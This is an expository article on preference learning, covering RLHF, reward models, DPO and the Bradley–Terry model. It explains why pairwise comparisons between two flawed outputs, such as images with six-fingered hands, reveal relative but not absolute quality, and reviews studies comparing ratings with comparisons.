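# Preference comparisons between flawed outputs: what they teach a model and what they leave out

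## Learning from comparisons, and the problem of two flawed candidates

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on judgements that one output is better than another. Developers apply it to chatbots and image generators that can already produce fluent answers or recognisable pictures, to bring those outputs closer to what people want. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF's fame to the release of ChatGPT.

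Suppose someone asks an image generator for a woman holding a cup and gets two pictures, both with six fingers on the hand around the cup. The first has soft light from a window, and the second is flat and grey. The person compares them and picks the first. The two pictures and the label "first is better" make up a preference pair, with one chosen and one rejected candidate. A learner can infer from the label that something about the first picture, probably the light, outweighed whatever the second had to offer for this prompt and this judge. The label would have been the same if both hands had been perfect and the person had made the same choice, so the learner can't infer from it that the hands are wrong, or how good the first picture is against a fixed standard (its absolute quality).

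*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem for image generators. Developers mostly build preference pairs from generated images, so the generator's quality limits both candidates, and the label only ranks them against each other. When both images have artifacts or look poor, the label becomes ambiguous, and a model can hardly infer from it what a desirable image would look like. The paper shows pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, a public collection, in which even the preferred image has an implausible detail or unnatural colours. These examples were selected, so they show that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

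### How people's choices become data

The method began with tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and its environment returns a reward, a number for how well it did. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer instead sees two stretches of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. The program has to produce behaviour the overseer prefers while asking for as few comparisons as possible.

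Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores. Similarly, Lambert notes that in writing, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example for language models. Its paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

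*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected image preferences from ordinary users through a web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and either picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and this repeated until the user changed the prompt. In a pilot, this design produced better engagement and better agreement between judges than showing either two or four images without a tie option. The interface had no button for saying that both images were bad. A user who disliked both could declare a tie, pick the less bad one and hope for a better replacement, or rewrite the prompt.

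Some projects collect more detail, such as ratings on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these answers to a chosen and a rejected output before training, which discards the extra detail.

### From labels to a trained model

Most training recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given outputs and so depends on having outputs worth copying. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example answers for this step, and the training data covered about 13,000 prompts. For an image model, a photograph of a woman with a normal hand around a cup would be a direct example of how to draw a hand.

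Comparisons enter afterwards, and to use them one needs an assumption about how judgements relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every output a hidden score r and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ (the logistic or sigmoid function) turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is 73%, and if A leads by two, it is 88%. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same 88% as scores of −7 and −9, because only the difference enters the formula. Anything that adds the same amount to both scores, as the six-fingered hand may do, therefore has no effect on the probability.

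A reward model puts this assumption to work. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. For each preference pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When the reward model scores the chosen output two points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen output two points lower instead, the loss is about 2.13, and training shifts the scores to correct the mistake. Once trained, the reward model replaces the human judge. The model in training produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. The loss doesn't set a zero point for the scores, so the InstructGPT team shifted them all to make the contractors' own written answers average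 0.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the trained model's own probabilities can play the part of the score. Write w for the chosen output, l for the rejected one, and π(w) for the probability that the model in training gives to w when it sees the prompt. A frozen copy, the reference model, gives the same output the probability π_ref(w). The DPO loss for one pair is

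−log σ( β · log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β · log[π(l) / π_ref(l)] ).

The loss falls as the model moves further towards the chosen output w than towards the rejected output l, with both movements measured from the start of training. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If the model doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update pushes the chosen output up and the rejected one down, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the push is strongest for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

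DPO uses the reference model only as the point from which it measures change, not as a standard of quality. The reference model is normally the SFT model, including its flaws. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues train a reference model on the chosen outputs, which may also be flawed.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn by predicting the noise added to training images. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Chen and colleagues use a version of DPO for these models that has the same form as the formula above, but with noise-prediction errors in place of the log-probabilities.

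### Shared defects, different defects and near-ties

Discussions of "bad pairs" often run together cases that affect a learner differently.

The pair with the cup contains a shared artifact, a defect present in both candidates. The judge may choose easily and the label may be perfectly reliable, but the label is about the light and gives no information about the fingers.

Suppose instead that the second picture has a normal hand and a smeared face, while the first still has six fingers. If the judge picks the first, the label shows that this judge minds a smeared face more than an extra finger. But the preferred picture also has the extra finger, so a learner with only this pair would have some reason to favour six-fingered hands. Other pairs, in which a normal hand beats a malformed one and little else differs, could correct that, but adding more pairs in which both pictures share the same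 defect could not.

In a near-tie, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected candidates is close to zero, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability near 50%, whether both pictures are superb or both are ruined. Some researchers drop such pairs. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares two generated versions of a written character under each of 1,333 conditions. Annotators looked for stray dots, a clean background and a faithful ink style. Pairs of equal quality were coded 0 and excluded from the dataset, whether both characters were clean or both were smudged.

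A labelling scheme can separate near-ties from pairs in which both images are flawed. *PosterReward* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to sort pairs of images into four classes: the first is better, the second is better, "Tie" when both are good and comparable, and "Both are bad" when both seriously fail the prompt. The last class still combines pairs with the same defect and pairs with different ones. It also removes some pairs in which a judge would have had a clear favourite. Near-ties and flawed pairs also overlap, since two pictures with the same bad hand and the same flat light are both flawed and nearly tied.

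### Two meanings of "ambiguous"

A preference label can be ambiguous in two ways. Sometimes the judge cannot tell which candidate is better, and sometimes the choice is clear but does not show what a desirable output would look like.

Judges can be uncertain, and can disagree, even about whether a picture has a defect. *ArtifactLens* (2026), a paper on detecting artifacts, lists controversial images from its human study in which the hand is blurry, partly hidden, very small or drawn in a style that might account for the apparent defect. On Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and colleagues to predict which image the original user had preferred. They scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing. Part of the difficulty was that the guessers did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Using more judges and leaving out close pairs both help with this kind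 of ambiguity.

Neither measure addresses the other kind. A hundred judges could all prefer the better-lit image of the woman with the cup, and the label would still contain no information about her fingers. This is the sense that matters to Chen and colleagues. According to the lay summary of *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, a comparison may reveal only "which imperfect image is relatively better". Researchers can see the difference between relative and absolute judgements when they collect both, because an image can win its comparison and still fail on its own. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) uses an AI judge, Gemini-3-Pro, for both. The judge gives each image a pass or a fail for anatomy and also compares two images made from the same prompt.

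The same holds for text. Lambert warns that the chosen answer is often not correct in any global sense and may only be clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternative. He adds that a model can still learn from a pair if the labels are good, even when every answer to the prompt is wrong. For example, a label that prefers a small arithmetic slip to a nonsensical answer can move a model toward better answers, even though neither answer is right.

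### Why both candidates tend to fail together

Both candidates normally come from the same source. In the DPO procedure, both outputs are sampled from the reference model, and most of the InstructGPT comparisons were between outputs of the team's own supervised models. This makes sense because, as Lambert reports, preference data works best when it comes from the current family of models. Different models have different tendencies, so a comparison between another family's outputs may not apply to the model being trained. The drawback is that if a model can't draw hands, both candidates will have bad hands.

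Public image collections are a little more mixed. Pick-a-Pic v2 holds 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026). Its images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some pairs compare images from the same model with different settings. Chen and colleagues observe that the builders of such collections typically sampled images straight from the generators, without explicit quality control.

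Using less closely related generators would solve only part of the problem, because some subjects are hard for all of them. Hands take up little of the picture and have a complicated structure, and *HandEval* (2025) finds that Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney all frequently produce extra fingers, missing fingers and distorted anatomy. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 participants looked for defects in 600 images from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. Most participants saw no defect in 136 of the images of objects and scenes, compared with only 18 of the images with people and hands. The generators did fail in different ways. Half of Imagen's images had a global defect, often an artificial, computer-graphics look, while Midjourney's looked more realistic but had errors in the details. Pairing images from these two generators would replace some pairs that share an artifact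 with pairs whose images have different defects.

Checking each image on its own before a comparison can rule out many pairs. *CSFlow* (2026) used human judgments to compare images from two methods, which were given the same prompt and the same random starting point and so produced nearly the same content. Participants first judged each image alone as correct or incorrect, and were told to forgive small faults such as odd textures or unreadable small print. Both images passed in 126 of the 381 pairs, and at least one failed in the other two thirds.

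## Theory: what a comparison can and cannot reveal

A preference label on two flawed pictures doesn't show how good either one is in absolute terms, or how much any defect they share lowers their quality. Other pairs can reveal the effect of the defect, but comparisons between generated pictures can't supply a fixed standard of quality, however many there are.

### Scores without a zero

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes none of its predictions. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because judges only compare outputs for the same prompt. A developer could raise every score for "a woman holding a cup" by 10 and lower every score for "a dog on a beach" by 10, and the scores would fit the data exactly as well as before. A score of 2 therefore doesn't mean that a picture is acceptable, or that it is better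 than a picture with a score of 1 for a different prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They prove that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and also lead to the same trained model, provided that training maximises reward with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best model under that penalty gives an output y the probability

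π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c to every reward multiplies both exp(r(y)/β) and Z by exp(c/β), and the factor cancels.

The missing zero point does no harm in a chatbot that has to answer every prompt, but it matters when a system can do something other than pick the best candidate, such as withhold a poor picture or generate another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that data are sufficient for a purpose if all the reward functions that fit them lead to the same result. A comparison of two pictures is therefore sufficient for choosing between them but not for deciding whether to show either, because some of the fitting functions put both pictures above any given threshold and others put both below it.

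DPO does produce scores with a zero, but it lies wherever the reference model started and so sets no standard.

In some tasks, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes what a program should do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points to tasks that end on success or failure. For example, a program in a maze might receive the same reward at every step until it finds the exit. If the reward is −1, it should leave as fast as possible, and if the reward is +1, it should stay inside forever. Comparisons between stretches of equal length can't distinguish these cases, because the constant adds the same total to both stretches.

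Skalse and colleagues show that the constant is no longer arbitrary when judges may also compare a stretch of behaviour with an empty one. An empty stretch has a total reward of 0 by definition, so the rate at which judges prefer the other stretch reveals that stretch's score. Anchors rely on the same idea, as does an accept-or-reject label, which sets a threshold directly.

### A defect in both candidates

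For the cost of a shared defect, suppose that judges score pictures of the woman with the cup by the rule

r = 1 × lighting − 3 × bad hand,

where lighting runs from 0 to 1 and "bad hand" is 1 for a malformed hand and 0 for a normal one.

| Picture | Lighting | Bad hand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | −2.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | −2.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

A leads B by 0.5, so judges choose A with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. If both hands had been normal, the scores would have been 0.8 and 0.3, with the same lead and probability. The penalty of 3 is in both scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

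It also drops out of training. In a model that adds up weighted features, the correction to a feature's weight (its gradient) is proportional to the difference in that feature between the chosen and the rejected picture. For A and B, the difference is 0.5 in lighting and 0 in hands, so even a million pairs like this one would change only the lighting weight, not the hand weight.

If judges compare A with C, which has B's dull light and a normal hand, they choose A with probability σ(−2.5), or about 8%. A developer who knows both rates can invert σ to turn 62% into a lead of 0.5 and 8% into a deficit of about 2.5. A and B differ only in lighting, by 0.5, so lighting must have a weight of 1. The same lighting difference contributes 0.5 when A is compared with C, which leaves −3 for the hand.

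This calculation needs choice rates and depends on how judges make mistakes. If judges always chose the higher-scoring picture, the developer would see only that A beats B and C beats A. With the lighting weight at 1, a hand penalty of 0.6 would fit those results as well as a penalty of 300. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise reveal the size of differences in reward, whereas error-free comparisons reveal only an order. They add that the advantage of noisy data depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

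A shared artifact is therefore a gap in the data's coverage. Picture C filled it by lacking the defect, and didn't have to be good overall. But adding C doesn't supply the missing zero. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the rates at 62% and 8%, even though every picture would then score well above zero.

### How much coverage matters

Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage with a number they call connectivity. Two scoring rules that a learner might end up with can disagree about the pairs in the dataset and about the outputs on which the developer will later use the reward model. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the first disagreement to the second, over all pairs of rules. Suppose the two pictures in every dataset pair have the same hands. Two rules that differ only in the weight they give to hands then agree on all the data but disagree about new pictures in which the hands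 vary, so connectivity is 0. The paper's bound on the learner's error contains 1 divided by connectivity, so it gives no guarantee in this case.

The other quantity in their analysis is the margin, the difference in true score between two outputs. An estimation error smaller than the margin can't reverse the order of a pair, so wide margins make ranking easier.

Simulations with 16 items and known scores tested how the smallest margin and connectivity relate to accuracy. Spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, widened the smallest margin and raised accuracy, especially when comparisons were few. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected items to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide enough.

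They also trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public text dataset. They tested all four on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and answers, using labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
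| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the narrowest margins but outperformed the two safety-focused collections. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its better coverage of the test pairs. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the test pairs came from UltraFeedback, which gave that collection an advantage, and because HH-RLHF came last even though it exceeded PKU-SafeRLHF on both measures.

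### What winners have more often than losers

The same paper describes what a learner gets out of a finished dataset. Suppose a developer draws winning outputs from one source and losing outputs, independently, from another. Write p+(y) for the probability of output y among winners and p−(y) for its probability among losers. The Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, with the score

r(y) = log [ p+(y) / p−(y) ].

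An output scores well if it is more common among winners than among losers. How common it is overall makes no difference.

Suppose 60% of the winning pictures and 60% of the losing pictures have a malformed hand, and whether a hand is malformed is unrelated to everything else in the picture. The malformed hand then contributes log(0.6/0.6) = 0, so a learner doesn't learn to favor malformed hands just because most winning pictures have them.

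Suppose instead that the defect occurs in 60% of winners and 80% of losers. A bad hand now adds log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 to the score and a normal hand adds log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, so the defect lowers the score by about one point. The model learns a clear penalty even though most of the preferred pictures have the defect.

Ordinary preference data don't meet the independence condition exactly, because a judge sorts two samples from one generator into a winner and a loser, so the formula is a rough guide to what the learner will favour. Pukdee and colleagues identify a more serious violation, in which someone makes the winner by editing the loser. In the lighting-and-hand example, someone could repair the hand in picture A and pair the old version with the new, so that the two differed only in the hand. But the winner would depend closely on the loser, and the Bradley–Terry model might describe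 a whole dataset of such pairs badly.

When the data do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the closest choice probabilities that scores can produce. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the data followed the model, and by 6.6 points when they did not.

### Defects that accompany something people like

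The case of equal frequencies assumed that hands had nothing to do with lighting. Suppose instead that the better-lit picture in every pair is the one with the extra finger, and that judges mind the finger only slightly, with a weight of −0.2. With a lighting difference of 0.5, the better-lit picture leads by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it usually wins.

The data reveal only this total. A learner that starts with both weights at 0 adjusts them in proportion to the differences between the outputs, which are 0.5 for lighting and 1 for the hand. It reaches the required lead of 0.3 with a lighting weight of 0.12 and a hand weight of +0.24, so it rewards the extra finger even though the judges disliked it.

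Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for DPO in *Selective Tie Learning*. They distinguish core features, which determine the preference, from spurious features, which only accompany it. A model can give weight to a spurious feature because winners have more of it on average, or because it correlates with a core feature and so partly predicts the winner. Both causes come from how the data were generated, so more data of the same kind does not fix the problem.

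Unlimited comparisons would reveal the weights of both light and fingers, as pictures A, B and C did, if three conditions held: judges followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the learner could represent their scoring rule, and light and fingers sometimes varied separately. In practice, any of these conditions may fail.

*RRM* (2024) added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in a text dataset and trained a reward model on the result. The paper then added the same prefix to some of a language model's answers and used the reward model to pick the best from each batch. Even this small change to the training data led the reward model to favour answers with the prefix, though these could be poor. The log-ratio formula would suggest this result, since the prefix appeared in a tenth of the chosen answers and almost none of the rejected ones.

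One way to reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature is to add ties, which are pairs that have the same core features, differ only in the spurious one, and have each side winning half the time. A tie changes nothing if the model already scores both sides equally. Otherwise, it moves the spurious feature's weight towards zero. Moya and colleagues find that a small, well-chosen set of ties can reduce the reliance about as much as a larger random set. They assume a pool of suitable ties is available and leave open how to construct reliable ones.

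Ties also train a model to be indifferent to the difference between two outputs, which is right for a meaningless prefix but wrong for a malformed hand. To teach the model to avoid malformed hands, raters should compare two images that have the same lighting but differ in whether the hand is normal, and prefer the one with the normal hand.

### When both candidates become less likely

DPO trains the model on differences too, and this has a side effect. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen output by 2 and that of the rejected output by 3. The chosen output is left with 14% of its original probability and the rejected one with 5%. With β at 0.1, the loss nevertheless improves from 0.693 to

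−log σ(0.1 × (−2 + 3)) = 0.644.

It would have improved by the same amount if the chosen output had gained 0.5 and the rejected one had lost 0.5.

Each DPO update pushes the chosen output's probability up and the rejected one's down, but the chosen output can still become less likely. Both probabilities depend on the same parameters, so when the outputs are similar, pushing one down can also lower the other. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

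Training OLMo-1B, a small language model, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, while "Yes" gained. The proposed explanation resembles the cancellation of shared features. The update follows the difference between the model's internal representations of the two words, so whatever they have in common, plausibly including their negative meaning, largely drops out. The remaining difference can make an unrelated or opposite word more likely.

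Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to an equivalent answer, for example from "Yes" to "yes". But when the same researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse unsafe requests, displacement lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this drop and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

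*DPO-Shift* (2025) later reports the same fall on test data as well as training data. In models that handle both images and text, *ACPO* (2026) finds that the chosen response's score rises briefly and then declines along with the rejected one's. Similarity may not fully explain the fall, since *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of it to a few outlier tokens (words or pieces of words) whose probability drops sharply.

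The DPO loss is derived from an objective that rewards good outputs and penalises drift from the reference model over all possible outputs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises drift only on outputs in the dataset. This matters for pairs of flawed outputs because, if some output outside the dataset deserves at least as high a reward as the candidates inside it, the best solution to the narrower objective cuts each candidate's probability to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value.

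When a prompt has two candidates, an output better than both nearly always exists, especially when both are flawed. If both images show six-fingered hands, making both less likely could be an improvement. But the loss for that pair doesn't determine where the probability goes, and it could go to normal hands or to smears.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, in four passes through the data. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with the original model's and preferred the trained model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. A modified loss kept the rate near 51% throughout, which prevented the decline but produced little gain. The theory concerns ideal solutions rather than the course of training,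 and the win rates come from one model and one dataset.

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO update raises an output's probability if that output wins comparisons more often than the current model implies. A poor output that usually beats worse ones can meet this condition.

### What a win rate can support

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that comparison data alone support only claims about win rates. Such data contain prompts, outputs from two competitors (which may be the same model), and the judges' choices. They argue that a measure of quality should rise when judges become more likely to prefer the model's output, and should weight prompts and outputs by how often they occur. They prove that the only measures with both properties are the win rate against a chosen competitor and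 variants that rescale the preference probabilities without changing their order.

Under Bradley–Terry, a model's average reward is also one of these rescaled win rates, plus a constant that comparisons do not determine. It therefore does not describe the model on its own, although it may seem to.

In the lighting-and-hand example, a developer could truthfully report that picture A beats B 62% of the time, although A beats C only 8% of the time. Each figure depends on the opposing picture as well as on A, and neither would support the claim that A is fit to publish.

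One can object that the proof assumes much of its conclusion, because it counts a measure as grounded only if the measure uses nothing beyond the comparisons. In practice, a developer who knows that a competitor is excellent can infer a good deal from beating it, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the comparisons.

A falling DPO loss supports even fewer conclusions than a win rate does. Zhang and Ranganath point out that a model can get better at ranking the two outputs in the dataset while shifting probability to a third output that judges like less. Developers who use DPO should therefore measure the win rate during training rather than rely on the loss.

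### Where the cancellation stops being exact

The bad hand that A and B share dropped out of their comparison because the scoring rule added separate terms for lighting and hands. Real judgements may not be additive. For instance, good light might make an extra finger more conspicuous. If the rule also included the term −0.8 × lighting × bad hand, A would score −2.84 and B −2.94, and judges would prefer A only 52% of the time. If both images had normal hands, judges would still prefer A 62% of the time.

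Under such a rule, pairs with shared defects do carry some information about the defect. By comparing them with pairs of pictures that have normal hands, a learner could discover that bad hands reduce the value of good light. But the penalty of 3 would still cancel in both kinds of pair, so the learner could not find out how much worse a bad hand makes the picture.

Reward models are also neural networks rather than sums of a few named features, so their parameters affect many features at once. An update driven by lighting can therefore change how the network scores hands. That change would come from the network's structure, and nothing in the pair would guide it toward more accurate scores.

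The Bradley–Terry model can also fail, and researchers can test it. Zhang and Ranganath note that if judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, then under the model they must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. A clearly different rate would mean that no single set of scores describes the judges.

A failure of this kind might let comparisons reveal some information about absolute quality. If judges stop paying attention when both pictures are terrible, they will choose each picture closer to 50% of the time, so a rate near 50% will be some evidence that the pictures are bad. But two excellent pictures that are nearly tied would also produce a rate near 50%. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to know in advance how attention depends on quality, and learning that requires judgements of single pictures.

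Additivity is easier to test. A researcher could add the same malformed hand to both pictures in many pairs and check whether judges still choose the better-lit one as often as before.

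## Judgement studies: comparing and rating the same outputs

The person who compared the two pictures of the woman with the cup said only which was better. Someone who rated each picture from 1 to 5 might have given the first a 2 and the second a 1. Those ratings give the same order, but they also show that neither picture is much good. Studies that collect both kinds of judgement suggest that ratings add this information but are noisier than comparisons. They also show that the answers available to the judge limit what a comparison can record.

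### The same paintings, compared and rated

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. Each of three categories (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures) had 50 paintings and five experts. The experts judged brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They rated each painting on each dimension with a whole number from 1 to 5, which produced 3,750 ratings. They also compared pairs of paintings within a category, choosing the first, the second or a tie on each dimension. They judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category, which produced 45,900 comparisons.

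The researchers then turned each expert's judgements into a ranking of the 50 paintings. They ranked the paintings directly from the ratings. For the comparisons, they used Elo, a method from chess that raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each contest. Four measures, averaged over the 15 combinations of category and dimension, show how consistent the rankings were.

| Measure | What it captures | Comparisons | Ratings |
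|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | Agreement among the five experts' rankings (1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Split-half correlation | Similarity between the rankings of two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Triplet separation | How often the ranking correctly separates a high, a medium and a low painting | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Pairwise accuracy | How often one expert's ranking orders two paintings as the group's does | 0.787 | 0.694 |

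Comparisons did better on all four. On Kendall's W they led in 14 of the 15 combinations, and the gap tended to be larger for subjective dimensions such as artistic conception. Each expert gave 50 ratings per dimension but 612 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when they equalised the number of judgements. They attribute this to experts using the scale differently. If one expert's 3 is another's 4, averaging their ratings mixes quality with scoring habits, whereas a comparison needs no shared scale.

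But the comparisons gave scores in arbitrary units, which the researchers couldn't compare across categories. They therefore used some of the ratings as anchors. They picked paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on, spread over different levels of the scale. After each pass through the comparisons, their procedure moved every anchor's score part of the way towards the value that matched its average rating. It then converted each painting's score q to the five-point scale with

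s = 1 + 4 · σ(aq + b),

where a and b are constants fitted to the anchors.

Suppose a is 1, b is 0, and two paintings have scores of −2 and −1.5. The formula puts them at 1.48 and 1.73, near the bottom of the scale. If both scores were 4 points higher, the formula would put them at 4.52 and 4.70. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would prefer the better painting 62% of the time in either case, so we can tell which pair of scores is right only from the anchors.

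As a check, the researchers recalculated the scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. The new scores differed from the originals by 0.157 points on average with anchors and by 0.282 without them. The scores agreed partly because both methods used the same anchors and the same conversion. This agreement shows that the choice of method matters little, but not that the scale is correct. Zhao and colleagues call it a scale that their experts agree on, not a universal one. They had also selected the paintings carefully, so the study doesn't test how experts handle two bad ones. It supports using comparisons to order respectable works and ratings to judge their level.

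### How often the two methods disagree

An older study of chatbot answers found much less agreement between ratings and comparisons. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, answer about 5,200 instructions five times each. Human annotators and the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo rated single answers from 1 to 7 and also compared answers in pairs, with the option of calling them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4 and two answers with the same rating were equal.

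| Ratings against comparisons | Humans (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One method gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper's main result is that the two methods disagree about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements involve a tie, and reversals are much rarer. But when both methods produced a winner from the human annotators' judgements, the winners differed about a third of the time.

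Judges who use the same method also disagree. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement. They gave half credit when only one side said "equal". Scoring the humans' ratings against their comparisons by the same rule gives 63%. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they pool annotators differently, but ordinary disagreement between judges may explain much of the 60%.

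Whether annotators compare or rate answers does seem to matter in some cases. In one example, the annotators who compared two answers preferred the second for its density and found the first dull. The annotators who rated the answers marked the second down heavily for being dense and not following the instructions. They gave the first an average score because it followed the instructions only in part. The comparison therefore favoured the answer with the lower rating, and it did not show that both answers had fallen short of the task. This is a single example that the researchers chose as an illustration.

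The choice between comparing and rating also affected their evaluation of trained systems. They used one reward model trained on comparisons and another trained on ratings to select answers from Alpaca. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the first system improved on plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the second by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the improvements were 4.3 and 5 points respectively.

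Annotators rated about 80% of the answers above 4 out of 7, so most of this evidence comes from answers they thought were decent.

### What a forced choice hides

Many comparison tasks require the judge to pick a winner. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) examine how this affects people who judge by several priorities at once. Such a person may feel conflict when strong priorities favour different options, or indifference when no priority gives a reason to choose. In their examples, which ask what a runaway trolley should spare, a choice between one's mother and 1,000 people produces conflict, while a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag produces indifference. If the person has to answer, the dataset stores the answer in the same form as a confident preference.

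A judge comparing flawed pictures may feel conflicted about whether a six-fingered hand is worse than a smeared face, or indifferent between two pictures with the same bad hand and the same flat lighting.

Suppose 100 people compare pictures A and B. Forty prefer A, 20 prefer B, and 40 are undecided. If the undecided people split evenly, the result is 60 to 40, the same as if 60 people firmly preferred A and 40 firmly preferred B. If A is on the left and the undecided people all pick the left picture, the result is 80 to 20. The Bradley–Terry model would then put A's lead at 1.39 instead of 0.41, although nobody's opinion of the pictures had changed.

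Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved their indecision at random, with a bias, or by always putting one priority ahead of the others. A learner that assumed a different pattern lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and a little on others. When the simulated people could report indecision, the learner needed considerably fewer comparisons, even if the report didn't distinguish conflict from indifference. Such a report indicates that the reasons on each side are weak or closely balanced, which a forced answer hides. Real judges might also use the option to avoid thinking about a hard case, and a simulation can't show how often they would.

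A judge who reports being undecided between two outputs still hasn't indicated how good either one is. Judges therefore also need an option to reject both, such as the "both bad" vote on some public platforms.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* let judges decline to choose between two clips of a program's behaviour, either by calling them equally good or by saying they couldn't compare them. The researchers stored an "equal" answer as half a vote for each clip, which trains the reward model to give both clips the same score. They left pairs that judges said they couldn't compare out of the database.

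The first clips came from an untrained program that acted at random, so judges probably saw many pairs in which neither clip came close to the desired behaviour. They could call such clips equal or incomparable, but neither answer recorded that both were poor. Calling them equal would bring their scores together without lowering them, and calling them incomparable would leave no record of the comparison.

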